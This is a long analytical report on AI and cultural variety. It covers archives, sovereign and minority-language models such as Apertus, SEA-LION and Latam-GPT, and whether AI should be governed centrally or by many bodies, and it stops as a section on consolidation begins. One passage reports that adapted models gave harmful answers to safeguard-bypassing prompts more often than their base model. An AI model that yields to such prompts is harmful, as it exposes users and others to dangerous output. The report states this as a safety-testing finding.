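Peterson's definition of effectively lost information is too broad when applied to later generations, because it includes information that an archive still holds but that everyone thinks is not worth looking up. Researchers were able to return to the neural network papers of the 1980s after decades of neglect because the papers still existed. The Roman recipe for concrete did not survive, and according to Peterson, nobody has fully rediscovered what made the concrete so durable.

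Most of the narrowing that researchers have measured so far is reversible. A developer whose model has collapsed can train another if somebody has kept the human-written text. Text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 will remain almost free of chatbot output, although it contains nothing that people learned later. New stories and essays that resemble one another do not destroy older ones. Scientists can usually return to a neglected topic too, since a protein that nobody studies this decade will still exist in the next.

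Archives cannot preserve what nobody recorded. If scientists neglect a melting glacier or an epidemic because there is too little data for AI to analyse, later scientists cannot make the missing observations. Unpublished null results can also disappear when the people who remember them retire.

In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior scientists. If AI caused the difference, fewer people may be learning the skills that archives don't record. But junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead research, and did so more than a year earlier than those who didn't, so AI could either help or harm training overall.

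Even a complete archive helps only people who have a reason to search it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that AI summaries are becoming easier to use than libraries, which gives the few companies behind them more influence over what people learn. Works that are neglected for a long time can also be lost permanently. Early Christian communities copied the texts they approved of and neglected or banned others, so the works of some authors, such as Basilides, survive only in what their opponents wrote about them. Digital copies are much cheaper than handwritten ones, but somebody still has to pay for storage and move old files to formats that new computers can read.

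## Do national and minority-language models preserve cultural variety?

A language stays alive only if people use it, though an archive can keep recordings of one that nobody speaks any more. AI may soon be part of much of that use, as people ask it to draft letters, translate forms and help children with homework. Some governments and communities are therefore building their own models. A sovereign model is one that a state or national institution builds or controls to serve its own languages, laws or interests. A minority-language model serves a smaller community, which may have no state to support it.

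The case for such models draws on an older idea in cultural policy. In UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001), member states called cultural diversity "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature" and wanted it recognised for the sake of present and future generations. They held that market forces alone cannot preserve it and that it widens everyone's range of options, which is close to Brown Weiss's principle. The declaration is not a treaty, but UNESCO's director-general at the time hoped it would one day have as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to UN News' *In a first, UNESCO adopts universal declaration on cultural diversity*.

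The comparison with biodiversity is imperfect because cultures can borrow from one another, which species mostly cannot do. UNESCO's members thought that creativity flourishes when cultures are in contact. A country could therefore use foreign AI heavily without losing its culture, as many countries have done with foreign books and films.

The worry is that AI learns mostly from one culture. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* that English made up roughly 92–95% of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. A model picks up customs from its training text, such as how people turn down an invitation or when children usually leave home. If most of that text is American, a Thai user may get answers in Thai that reflect American assumptions. Training on local text may not prevent this, since earlier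 research found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic.

### Building a model for a smaller language

Developers need text to train language models, and many languages have little available. Kambale and Sankara (2026), in *Pearl-Chat*, gathered about 3.3 million tokens of Luganda, which more than 10 million people speak in East Africa. About half came from the Bible, and Wikipedia supplied only 350 articles. A model trained mostly on scripture may get the grammar right but sound unnatural in everyday conversation. They used the text to train a tiny model with 8.5 million parameters and report nearly perfect scores, but the test had only six questions, which is very weak evidence of how well the model writes Luganda.

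They also built their own tokeniser to cut the text into units. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together in sample text into one unit, until it has 8,192 units. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single units and Luganda words break into fragments. The parts of the Luganda word *obunaabayamba* ("that will help them") mark the subject, the tense and the object, and cuts in the wrong places make those parts harder to recognise.

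Their tokeniser used 16 tokens for a ten-word Luganda sentence, compared with 32 for GPT-4o's and 34 for Llama 3's. One sentence gives only a rough estimate of the difference. But companies usually charge by the token, so a Luganda speaker could pay about twice as much for the same text, and the model could process only half as much text at once.

The largest choice is whether to train a model from scratch or adapt an existing one. Training from scratch lets the developers choose all the data, but it takes far more text and computing power than are available for most small languages. Adaptation needs much less of both. The developers take an open-weight model, continue its training on local text, and then show it examples of good answers in the local language. *SEA-LION* describes this process for a family of models from Singapore, whose developers trained versions of Llama and Google's Gemma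 on a further 200 billion tokens of English, computer code and Southeast Asian languages.

Most of what an adapted model has learned comes from its base model. SEA-LION's developers built a later version on Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Qwen had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens and that the adaptation added 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages, or about one for every 360. The added tokens have more influence than their share of the total, because they come last and concentrate on a few languages. But whatever the base model absorbed about family life, politics or good manners probably remains unless the new text contradicts it.

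### Four projects

Switzerland's Apertus is the most independent of the large projects. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. They left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. The later stage, which trained the model to answer users, covered only 149 languages.

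AI Singapore, a national programme, develops SEA-LION with government money and gives the models away. They cover at least 13 regional languages. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates Latam-GPT, which appeared in February 2026. More than 60 institutions across eight countries helped adapt Llama 3.1 for it, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* reports that the developers used local material that a global company might never collect, such as court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

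The costs are hard to compare. Latam-GPT cost $550,000, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*, with most of the money coming from a regional development bank and the Chilean centre itself. The Swiss supercomputing centre contributed over 10 million hours of processor time to Apertus and related research, according to Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company that supports the project. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that time would be worth more than $20 million. Singapore's 70 million Singapore dollar programme for regional language models pays for more than SEA-LION.

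Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by its first anniversary, although its community manager knew of only about 70 deployments outside the project. The canton of Ticino translates official documents with a version that a local company adapted. The canton's migration office benefits most because it handles sensitive papers in many languages. In Basel, the news site Bajour uses Apertus to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to CSCS (2026). An engineer at the company that adapted Ticino's version estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at its release. An update in July 2026 narrowed the gap, but a Zurich agency that tested the new version still found it less faithful to its sources than commercial models.

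Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, works on a much smaller scale and started with speech. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, collected about 300 hours of labelled recordings in ten days, and used them to build speech recognition for the language. It keeps control of the recordings and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori. This licence protects the community from companies that would sell its language back to it, but it can also keep the language out of widely used models.

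New Zealand's government has accepted part of this approach. Its guidance tells public agencies to consult Māori tribes about generative AI and respect Māori control of data, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). Of the 135 countries in the index, 47 had a policy framework that addressed cultural and linguistic diversity in AI by September 2025, and 52 had government projects on it. Most of the frameworks only encourage diversity, and few require developers to use varied data or adapt their systems to local conditions. The counts therefore measure government interest and don't show whether any language has benefited.

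### Does a local model understand its own country better?

Chae and colleagues tested ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. They took 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question asked which of four festivals was not among the major holidays of the Joseon dynasty. The table gives the share of correct answers for a model made in or for each region, for GPT-4o, and for a small version of Llama 3:

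| Language | Local or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% | 46% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% | 82% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% | 38% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61% | 95% | 62% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46% | 73% | 47% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o in its own language. Chae and colleagues seem right to conclude that local origin alone does not guarantee local understanding, but origin does make a difference. HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, did far better in Korean than the large French and Chinese models, which scored 57% and 56%. A small version of Qwen also scored 85% in Chinese, so a large amount of local data can make up for a model's small size.

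The Norwegian and Thai results are more discouraging. Both models are adaptations of the same small Llama 3, so the last column shows roughly what adaptation achieved on these questions. It brought no real improvement, since the gaps of about one percentage point amount to only one to three questions. Nordic-Llama3 also came from Sweden and was meant for the Nordic languages in general, so Norwegian may not have been its strongest language.

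The researchers then asked 15 native speakers, two or three per language, to rate written answers and stories from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. GPT-4o's answers about Norwegian customs scored 5.0 for how well they fitted Norwegian norms, while Nordic-Llama3's scored 1.8. In Korean, GPT-4o scored higher on questions about customs (4.8 against HyperClovaX's 4.3), but HyperClovaX scored higher at continuing a passage from a Korean novel (4.7 against 4.3). With so few raters, the Korean differences could easily be chance, but the Norwegian one is probably too large for that.

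Adaptation also weakened the models' safeguards. Chae and colleagues tested each model with 750 prompts designed to bypass its safeguards and elicit harmful answers. The small Llama 3 produced harmful answers to 15.6% of them, and the Thai and Nordic adaptations did so roughly two to three times as often. But global models may also be unsafe in smaller languages. In a 2025 exercise described by Adams and colleagues, Singapore tested AI systems in ten Asia-Pacific languages and found weaker safeguards in the regional languages than in English.

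These results cover models from 2024 or earlier, and newer adaptations seem better. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, a version of SEA-LION built on Gemma 3 ranked first in Tamil and Filipino and fourth of 55 models overall on a test of Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore runs that test itself, so independent results would be more convincing.

Exam questions are also a limited measure of culture. A foreign model can answer questions about Norwegian history correctly and still give advice that Norwegians would not give. The native speakers' ratings cover some of this, but they measure whether an answer fits mainstream norms. The study did not test whether a model could represent people who disagree with those norms.

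### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A model made for a local language can be foreign in almost every other respect. Latam-GPT's developers started from Meta's model and built the first version on Amazon's cloud. The current SEA-LION uses Qwen's tokeniser, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. Even Apertus runs on software adapted from Nvidia's and uses a tokeniser from the French company Mistral, though its developers chose it because it treated 55 languages more equally than three other tokenisers did. All these models are transformers and depend on the same few chip makers as other models.

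Alibaba cannot withdraw the copies of Qwen that AI Singapore already has, but it could stop publishing new versions. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that AI Singapore has limited that risk by building versions of SEA-LION on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. The Apertus version is a good sign for anyone who wants more alternatives, because it builds on a publicly funded European model to serve Southeast Asian languages.

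Shared base models are the more serious problem for cultural variety. If 30 countries each adapted the same version of Qwen, they would have 30 sovereign models with different vocabularies. In Stirling's terms, variety would be high but disparity low. Pairs of models with the same base architecture already tend to choose the same wrong answers more often than other pairs do, and the adapted models could likewise share their base model's moral assumptions.

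### Sovereignty as a product

Companies have noticed the demand for independent AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive at the time of Nvidia, which sells the chips for sovereign AI, told a government summit in 2024 that it "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) describe how firms now market "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, and warn that the sellers may end up defining "sovereign". A government can announce an independent AI programme while most of the money and expertise stays with American companies.

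Yew and colleagues compare this with the agreements that gave American and British oil companies control over land in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The countries kept formal authority over their territory but had much less power over what happened there. Yew and colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to buy a resource and the AI companies offer to supply one, but they add that a supplier may also extract something, such as data. They recommend measuring how much technology a project transfers and tracing where its data go. Apertus does well by that standard, since its developers have published the training code, the data recipes and intermediate versions of the model, and people in Switzerland know how to build the next one.

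### Variety between countries and within them

South Korea's interest in sovereign models grew partly out of a territorial dispute. GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. The South Korean government holds that there is no dispute. According to Yew and colleagues, GPT-4's answer encouraged Korean developers to build models that reflect the national position.

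Such a model adds to the variety of AI in the world, but it may reduce the variety that any one person encounters. Suppose the citizens of two countries disagree among themselves about a past war between the two, and each government builds a model that gives only the official account. The world then has two accounts, but most people hear only one. By Mill's reasoning that would be a loss, because these citizens would have less to compare than if they had all used one foreign model that described both sides. Yew and colleagues quote other researchers who warn that governments may use digital sovereignty to disguise tighter control.

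National models can also neglect minorities without any censorship. Latam-GPT's developers trained it mainly in Spanish and Portuguese and plan to add Indigenous languages later. It may help Latin America stay independent of the United States but do nothing for Quechua speakers, or even make Spanish more convenient for them. This is a familiar problem with national institutions. Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted ownership and control of their data against the federal government. UNESCO's members anticipated some of this when they tied cultural diversity to the rights of minorities and Indigenous peoples and ruled out invoking that diversity to justify human rights violations.

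A model can be publicly owned without being politically controlled. Apertus comes from universities, and anyone can inspect it, change it or build a rival from it. A closed model that a ministry required every school to use would be a very different inheritance, even if both models counted as sovereign.

### One model with many outlooks

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train a model to represent many values and points of view. Developers usually train a model towards a single idea of a good answer. If pluralistic alignment worked, a country might not need its own model to have its views represented. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three versions of the idea in 2024. An "Overton" model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" model answers from an outlook the user chooses. A "distributional" model gives each answer about as often as people in some population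 would.

Suppose 60% of a country's people think that adults should live with their ageing parents and 40% disagree. A model that always gives the most common answer would say yes every time, while a distributional model would say no in 40% of its answers. The distributional model would therefore weaken minority views less when people repeat what it says. But how well it represents a minority depends heavily on which population it is matched to. Luganda speakers are roughly one in 800 of the world's people, so a model matched to the whole world would give a view that only they hold in about one in 800 answers. A steerable model would serve them better if its developers had learned their outlook and users thought to ask for it.

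In *Plurification in/of language technology*, Koch and Giunchiglia (2026) doubt that developers can represent cultures by adding more examples of them to today's systems. Cultures change and contain disagreements, and communities differ over what counts as knowledge. One technique they discuss stores concepts separately from the words of any language and records where a language has no word for a concept. Developers can then link two small languages without going through English. Koch and Giunchiglia also want communities to help design and govern the technology, which a distant company may have little reason to allow. Their criticism also applies to national models, since a ministry, like a company, can reduce a culture to a list of examples.

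For people alive now, one capable model designed to represent many outlooks is often a better choice than a national or minority-language model. GPT-4o was more accurate about Norway than a model built for the Nordic countries, and users can quickly get several points of view from it. Few small communities could pay for a comparable model.

Later generations would depend on whoever owned that model. The owner could drop an unprofitable language, change which opinions count as reasonable, or do both by accident in an update, and every community would be affected at once. Koch and Giunchiglia also point out that keeping up with cultural change is expensive and never ends. A company might well stop paying for a language with few customers, and a model that still used the Luganda of 2026 in 2080 would be more a historical record than a reflection of the living language.

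National and community projects protect better against this, mostly through what they leave behind besides the model, since any particular model will probably be obsolete within a few years. AI Singapore has moved between base models from three companies and used one from Switzerland, and its text collections, tests and trained staff remained useful each time. Te Hiku Media's recordings could likewise train systems that nobody has designed yet, as long as someone keeps the recordings in usable form.

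So the two approaches are more compatible than they look. A global model can represent Māori or Luganda speakers well only if somebody has recorded how they speak and what they disagree about, which those communities are best placed to do. If they keep control of the recordings and let several developers use them, later speakers could have a good global model and still be able to build their own. Training many national models on one foreign base, with little new local data, would probably leave later speakers worse off than either approach would.

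## Should AI be governed by one international body or by many?

Switzerland did not need another country's permission to train Apertus, nor did Te Hiku Media to build speech recognition for Māori. A single international body with power over AI could protect projects like these or forbid them. Later generations would inherit that body and its rules, and might want to change, leave or replace it.

### Centralised and polycentric governance

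*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization, while hundreds of separate treaties deal with the environment. In polycentric governance, many overlapping and partly independent authorities make rules and adjust to one another.

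The best-known defender of governance by many bodies was Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police departments. Small departments generally patrolled streets and answered calls at least as well as large ones, though sharing crime laboratories made sense. In 2010 she applied the same reasoning to climate change.

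Ostrom thought overlapping authorities learn from one another because each tries its own rules and the others can see the results. They also limit the harm from mistakes, because a bad rule applies only where its maker has authority, and a neighbouring or higher authority can step in.

Suppose each of five countries with equal populations has a 20% chance of adopting an AI rule that turns out badly. If they choose independently, the chance that all five make the mistake is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A single world regulator with the same judgement would have a 20% chance of imposing a bad rule on everyone. The average number of people who start out under a bad rule is the same in both cases, but with five countries, those with a bad rule can see a better one working elsewhere and copy it.

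They lose this advantage if they all start by copying the same law. Containment also fails when harm crosses borders, as it would if one country let a company publish a dangerous open-weight model. Ostrom thought small authorities needed larger ones to deal with local tyrants and with people who leave the effort to others.

### What earlier treaties suggest

Cihon and colleagues draw on the history of other treaties to weigh six considerations, starting with political power. The WTO made equal treatment of all its members a basic rule of world trade. It became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. Environmental treaties have no central authority and sometimes contradict one another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse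 gases. Governments did not agree to phase these down until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. A central AI body could prevent such contradictions, but the WTO's effect on environmental treaties suggests that it might also discourage useful rules in neighbouring fields.

Centralisation can also make participation easier. There are so many environmental treaties that lawyers speak of "treaty congestion". Each has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, and poorer countries and civil society groups struggle to keep up. In AI, every separate body also has to hire machine-learning experts, who are scarce. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. That is a good reason to pool expertise, though countries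 can do so without having a single regulator.

Large agreements take a long time, however. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Governments adopted the Cape Town Agreement on the safety of fishing vessels in 2012, after versions from 1977 and 1993 had failed to take effect, and it will enter into force in February 2027, according to Marine Technology News' *Argentina Accedes Cape Town Agreement, Entry into Force February 2027* (2026). A treaty on today's language models could be obsolete before it took effect.

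Once it exists, a central body may be brittle, meaning that it stops working when circumstances change. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization, which had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, and they cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. If many bodies share the work, governance would fail completely only if all of them failed at once. But many bodies can suffer from lobbying too, because powerful states and companies can afford to send representatives to every meeting.

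Any treaty has to trade off how many countries join against how much it demands of them. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate dropped most legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States left anyway. Smaller agreements can avoid part of this problem. The US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership won climate commitments, though only voluntary ones, from countries that the stricter Kyoto Protocol did not bind. AI presents the same difficulty, because the states that lead in AI are probably the most reluctant to accept global rules.

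Having many bodies also allows forum shopping, in which states or companies take an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property away from a UN trade body that developing countries preferred, first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Less powerful groups occasionally benefit too. Campaigners against landmines won a ban through a new treaty created outside the usual forum, and opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same.

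The last consideration is policy coordination. A central body makes this easier, but it can also develop without one. Many organisations have tried to reduce greenhouse gases in their own fields, often at the request of the UN climate convention's members. The WTO grew out of an earlier general trade agreement and many smaller treaties, though this took decades. Cihon and colleagues doubt that a "free market" of AI institutions would coordinate so well, because a few great powers would dominate it.

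These cases are examples, not a systematic comparison of centralised and decentralised regimes. Cihon and colleagues accept that the WTO's strength may have come from American support more than from its structure. Events support that reading. In December 2019, the WTO's appeal body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

They conclude that design matters more than the degree of centralisation, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they recommend watching whether AI institutions contradict one another, work together and fill gaps in the rules.

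### Rules and institutions in late 2026

The UN has created two bodies for AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's first report. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that neither body can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

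The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a binding treaty on AI and human rights. It had 21 signatories by September 2026, including the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The EU ratified it in May, but the treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, according to Eunews. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, describes trade-offs that the negotiators made to reach consensus. They accepted weaker commitments in exchange for wider participation, which is a common compromise.

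China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include sharing technology with poorer countries and aligning national rules and standards. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding treaty in July 2026. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had ratified the treaty, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). None of the original signatories belonged to the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies (*Waico*, The Business Times).

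The EU and some American states already have laws that bind companies. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few and sets safety requirements for others. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. In September 2026, six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI the same month. A network of national AI institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute, works on common methods for testing models but cannot require anyone to use those methods.

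| Arrangement | Binding force | How people can change or leave it |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | The General Assembly can pass a new resolution |
| Council of Europe convention | Binds countries that ratify it, once it takes effect | Any party can leave, but all must accept an amendment |
| WAICO | Binds members that ratify its treaty, once it takes effect | Members can leave with a year's notice |
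| EU AI Act | Binds companies that supply or use AI in the EU | The European Parliament and a large majority of national governments can amend it |
| US state laws | Bind the companies they cover | The states can amend them and Congress can override them |
| White House accord | None | A company can stop complying |
| US–China dialogue | None | Either government can end it |
| Network of AI institutes | None | Members can leave |

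By the standards Cihon and colleagues suggested, these arrangements are only partly organising themselves. The UN panel and the network of institutes give governments some shared evidence. But rival groups are also forming. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and other inputs to AI. The most dangerous gap is in governing AI that could cause catastrophic harm. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, says governments lack the tools to do this, nationally and internationally, according to allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*.

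### A nuclear agency or a CERN for AI

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for the most advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether countries' nuclear material matches what they have declared. The AI authority could inspect large data centres, require audits and limit the use of models above some level of capability or computing power.

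The comparison with nuclear inspection works better for chips than for models. Anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them in minutes, whereas uranium is hard to produce and move unnoticed. Like uranium, the chips that train leading models are physical objects, and few companies make them. According to The Standard, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Inspectors could therefore cover most of that computing power through agreements with two governments, but the agency could achieve little if either refused.

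CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a model for shared research rather than inspection. Some proposals based on it would merge the development of the most advanced AI into one international project. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) has a more modest aim, citing CERN to argue for shared scientific infrastructure so that governments can agree on how to measure and test AI. Countries can also leave CERN and rejoin, as Spain did in 1969 and 1983.

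Finlay also points to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which governments agreed to create in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. She says its common framework contributed to a dramatic fall in accident rates. Better engines and navigation must have helped too. Aviation regulators could also learn from frequent accidents, but nobody would want to rely on learning that way for catastrophic AI risks.

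Supporters of a single body can also appeal to fairness. At WAICO's launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras agrees that AI needs global regulation and thinks the UN should have provided it. But a seat in a global organisation does not guarantee much influence, and countries without chips or experts could have little power there too.

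### Polycentric replies

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026), in *Moving beyond competition*, propose building international cooperation domain by domain. For example, health agencies might agree on how to test diagnostic AI while military officials negotiate separately about weapons, so a breakdown in the military talks need not stop the work on health. The weakness of this approach is that the same general-purpose model may help a doctor, a hacker and an army, so somebody still has to govern the model itself.

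*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, based on federalism and the separation of powers, in which people, the state, enterprises and some advanced AI systems can each check the others through overlapping institutions. It treats these AI systems as a fourth actor in society because they increasingly make important decisions and shape what people know, but doesn't claim that they are conscious or are persons.

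Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also criticize the present patchwork, arguing that laws borrow their categories from older technologies and treat the same AI system as a product, a platform or infrastructure, which leads to contradictory rules. They cite a survey of governance documents which found that regulators concentrate on AI that is already in use or nearly so. By then, developers have made design choices that later rules may be unable to undo. Fifty regulators who all examine AI this late would share the same weakness, much as five providers can share the flaws of one base model.

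Their proposal assumes liberal democracies with market economies and leaves other political systems for separate study. It may therefore be useful within the EU or the United States, but it does not yet cover how democratic countries and China should govern AI together.

### Changing or leaving an inherited body

Later generations could find a world AI body hard to reform, even if its founders meant well. In 1945 the UN's founders gave five countries a veto over amendments to its charter, and any of the five can still block an attempt to remove that veto. Smaller changes can also take years. In 2016 ICAO's members agreed to add four seats to its 36-member council, but the change needed 128 ratifications and didn't get the last of them until June 2026, according to the Centre for Aviation's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026).

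A renewal date can help, as Jefferson hoped, but governments can remove it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Any of the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers can block an amendment, while any member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it would in 2003. Amending the treaty is therefore much harder than leaving it, and a country that dislikes one provision may have to accept it or leave the treaty altogether.

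WAICO seems more flexible, since no member has a formal veto over its decisions. Its council tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend, so with 38 members at least 26 must be there, and 18 votes could carry a decision even if all 26 voted. In practice, China will have much more influence than its one vote suggests, because it started the organisation, hosts it and has most of the members' combined computing power. Magliveras also notes that the treaty needs only three ratifications to take effect, so the organisation could begin with very few members.

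A country's right to leave an international body protects it from a bad institution but can also weaken a good one. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, according to The Independent's *Full list as Trump announces US leave 66 key international organizations*. Of these, 31 were part of the UN, and one was the UN climate convention, which no country had left before. If the United States left a world AI regulator, the regulator would lose its authority over most of the largest AI supercomputers. Dividing the work among many bodies does not fully solve this problem, because a government can decide to leave many of them at once.

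National and regional laws are usually easier to amend. The EU changed its AI Act in 2026, two years after adopting it, and postponed many of the requirements for high-risk systems. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had warned that the proposed changes would lead to the release of unsafe AI. Easy amendment lets later generations correct a law, but it also lets the present generation weaken it before they inherit it.

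A polycentric arrangement can become locked in too. Each body has staff, a budget and a mandate to defend, and companies invest in complying with its rules. Later generations might decide that they need one strong authority and find that dozens of existing bodies obstruct it. The contradiction over hydrofluorocarbons lasted 29 years partly because no institution had the power to settle it.

An institution is probably easier to replace when its successor can develop while it still operates, as the WTO developed from earlier trade agreements. A central body makes this harder if its treaty forbids members from joining rival arrangements or if it employs nearly all the experts. A treaty could instead guarantee members the right to run their own tests and form other groups.

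### One strict rule and variety elsewhere

A mixed design would set a single global rule for the few dangers that could harm everyone and leave other questions to many authorities. Countries might all forbid the release of models that help people make biological weapons, for example, but set their own rules on AI in schools, courts and hospitals. Parts of this idea appear in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement calls for international coordination on emergencies, safety assurance and research into verification, and also encourages national AI safety institutes.

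Forum shopping is the main reason to treat catastrophic risks differently. Suppose a developer has a dangerous model and can release it from any of five countries, each of which has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single, equally careful world regulator would have a 5% chance of approving it. If the developer needed approval from both the world regulator and one of the five countries, the chance would fall to 0.05 × 0.23, or about 1.1%. Overlapping authorities of this kind would be safer than a single one, provided that they tested the model in different ways and did not rely on each other's results.

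But requiring two approvals means that regulators will wrongly reject more harmless models. That would be especially hard on small developers, which have less money for tests, and on unusual paradigms, which may not fit tests designed for transformers. The global rule therefore needs to cover only a few dangers, but officials will often be tempted to extend it. Governments disagree about whether mass unemployment or political propaganda would count as a catastrophe, and a government that wanted to suppress foreign AI could call almost anything a catastrophe.

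The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, as long as majorities of both richer and poorer countries agree, and the new limits bind all members. Adding a new group of chemicals, as members did in Kigali, takes an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let members adjust a technical threshold by vote as models improve, but require new ratifications to cover another kind of danger. Later governments could then update the rule quickly without automatically inheriting a much broader one.

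A strict rule would need some limit on exit, since a country that could leave overnight might train a dangerous model the next day. A long notice period, with inspections continuing until it ends, would give other countries time to respond. Easy exit makes sense for most other AI rules, because it lets countries try something new and lets bad rules lose support. One treaty for both kinds of rule would force members to accept the same exit terms for each, so separate agreements seem better.

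A narrow rule is easier to start while computing power is concentrated, because the United States and China could cover most large training runs between them. If cheaper chips or better methods later let 30 countries train dangerous models, later generations would need agreement from many more governments and much more intrusive inspections. A rule that only two countries had negotiated might then have little legitimacy with the other 28.

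Even under a global regulator, countries would benefit from keeping their own testers. If every government relied on the regulator's results for decades, few people outside it would know how to spot its mistakes or take over if it failed. National AI institutes could keep those skills in use by repeating some of the regulator's tests and running some of their own.

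## What safety does consolidation buy, and what might it cost successors?

A global rule against dangerous models would still leave several companies building the most capable permitted models, and any of them might make a mistake that regulators missed. Governments could lower that risk by allowing fewer developers, or only one. Successors would be less likely to live with the aftermath of a catastrophe, but more likely to inherit a monopoly they could not remove.

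### When one failure harms everyone

If each of n developers independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

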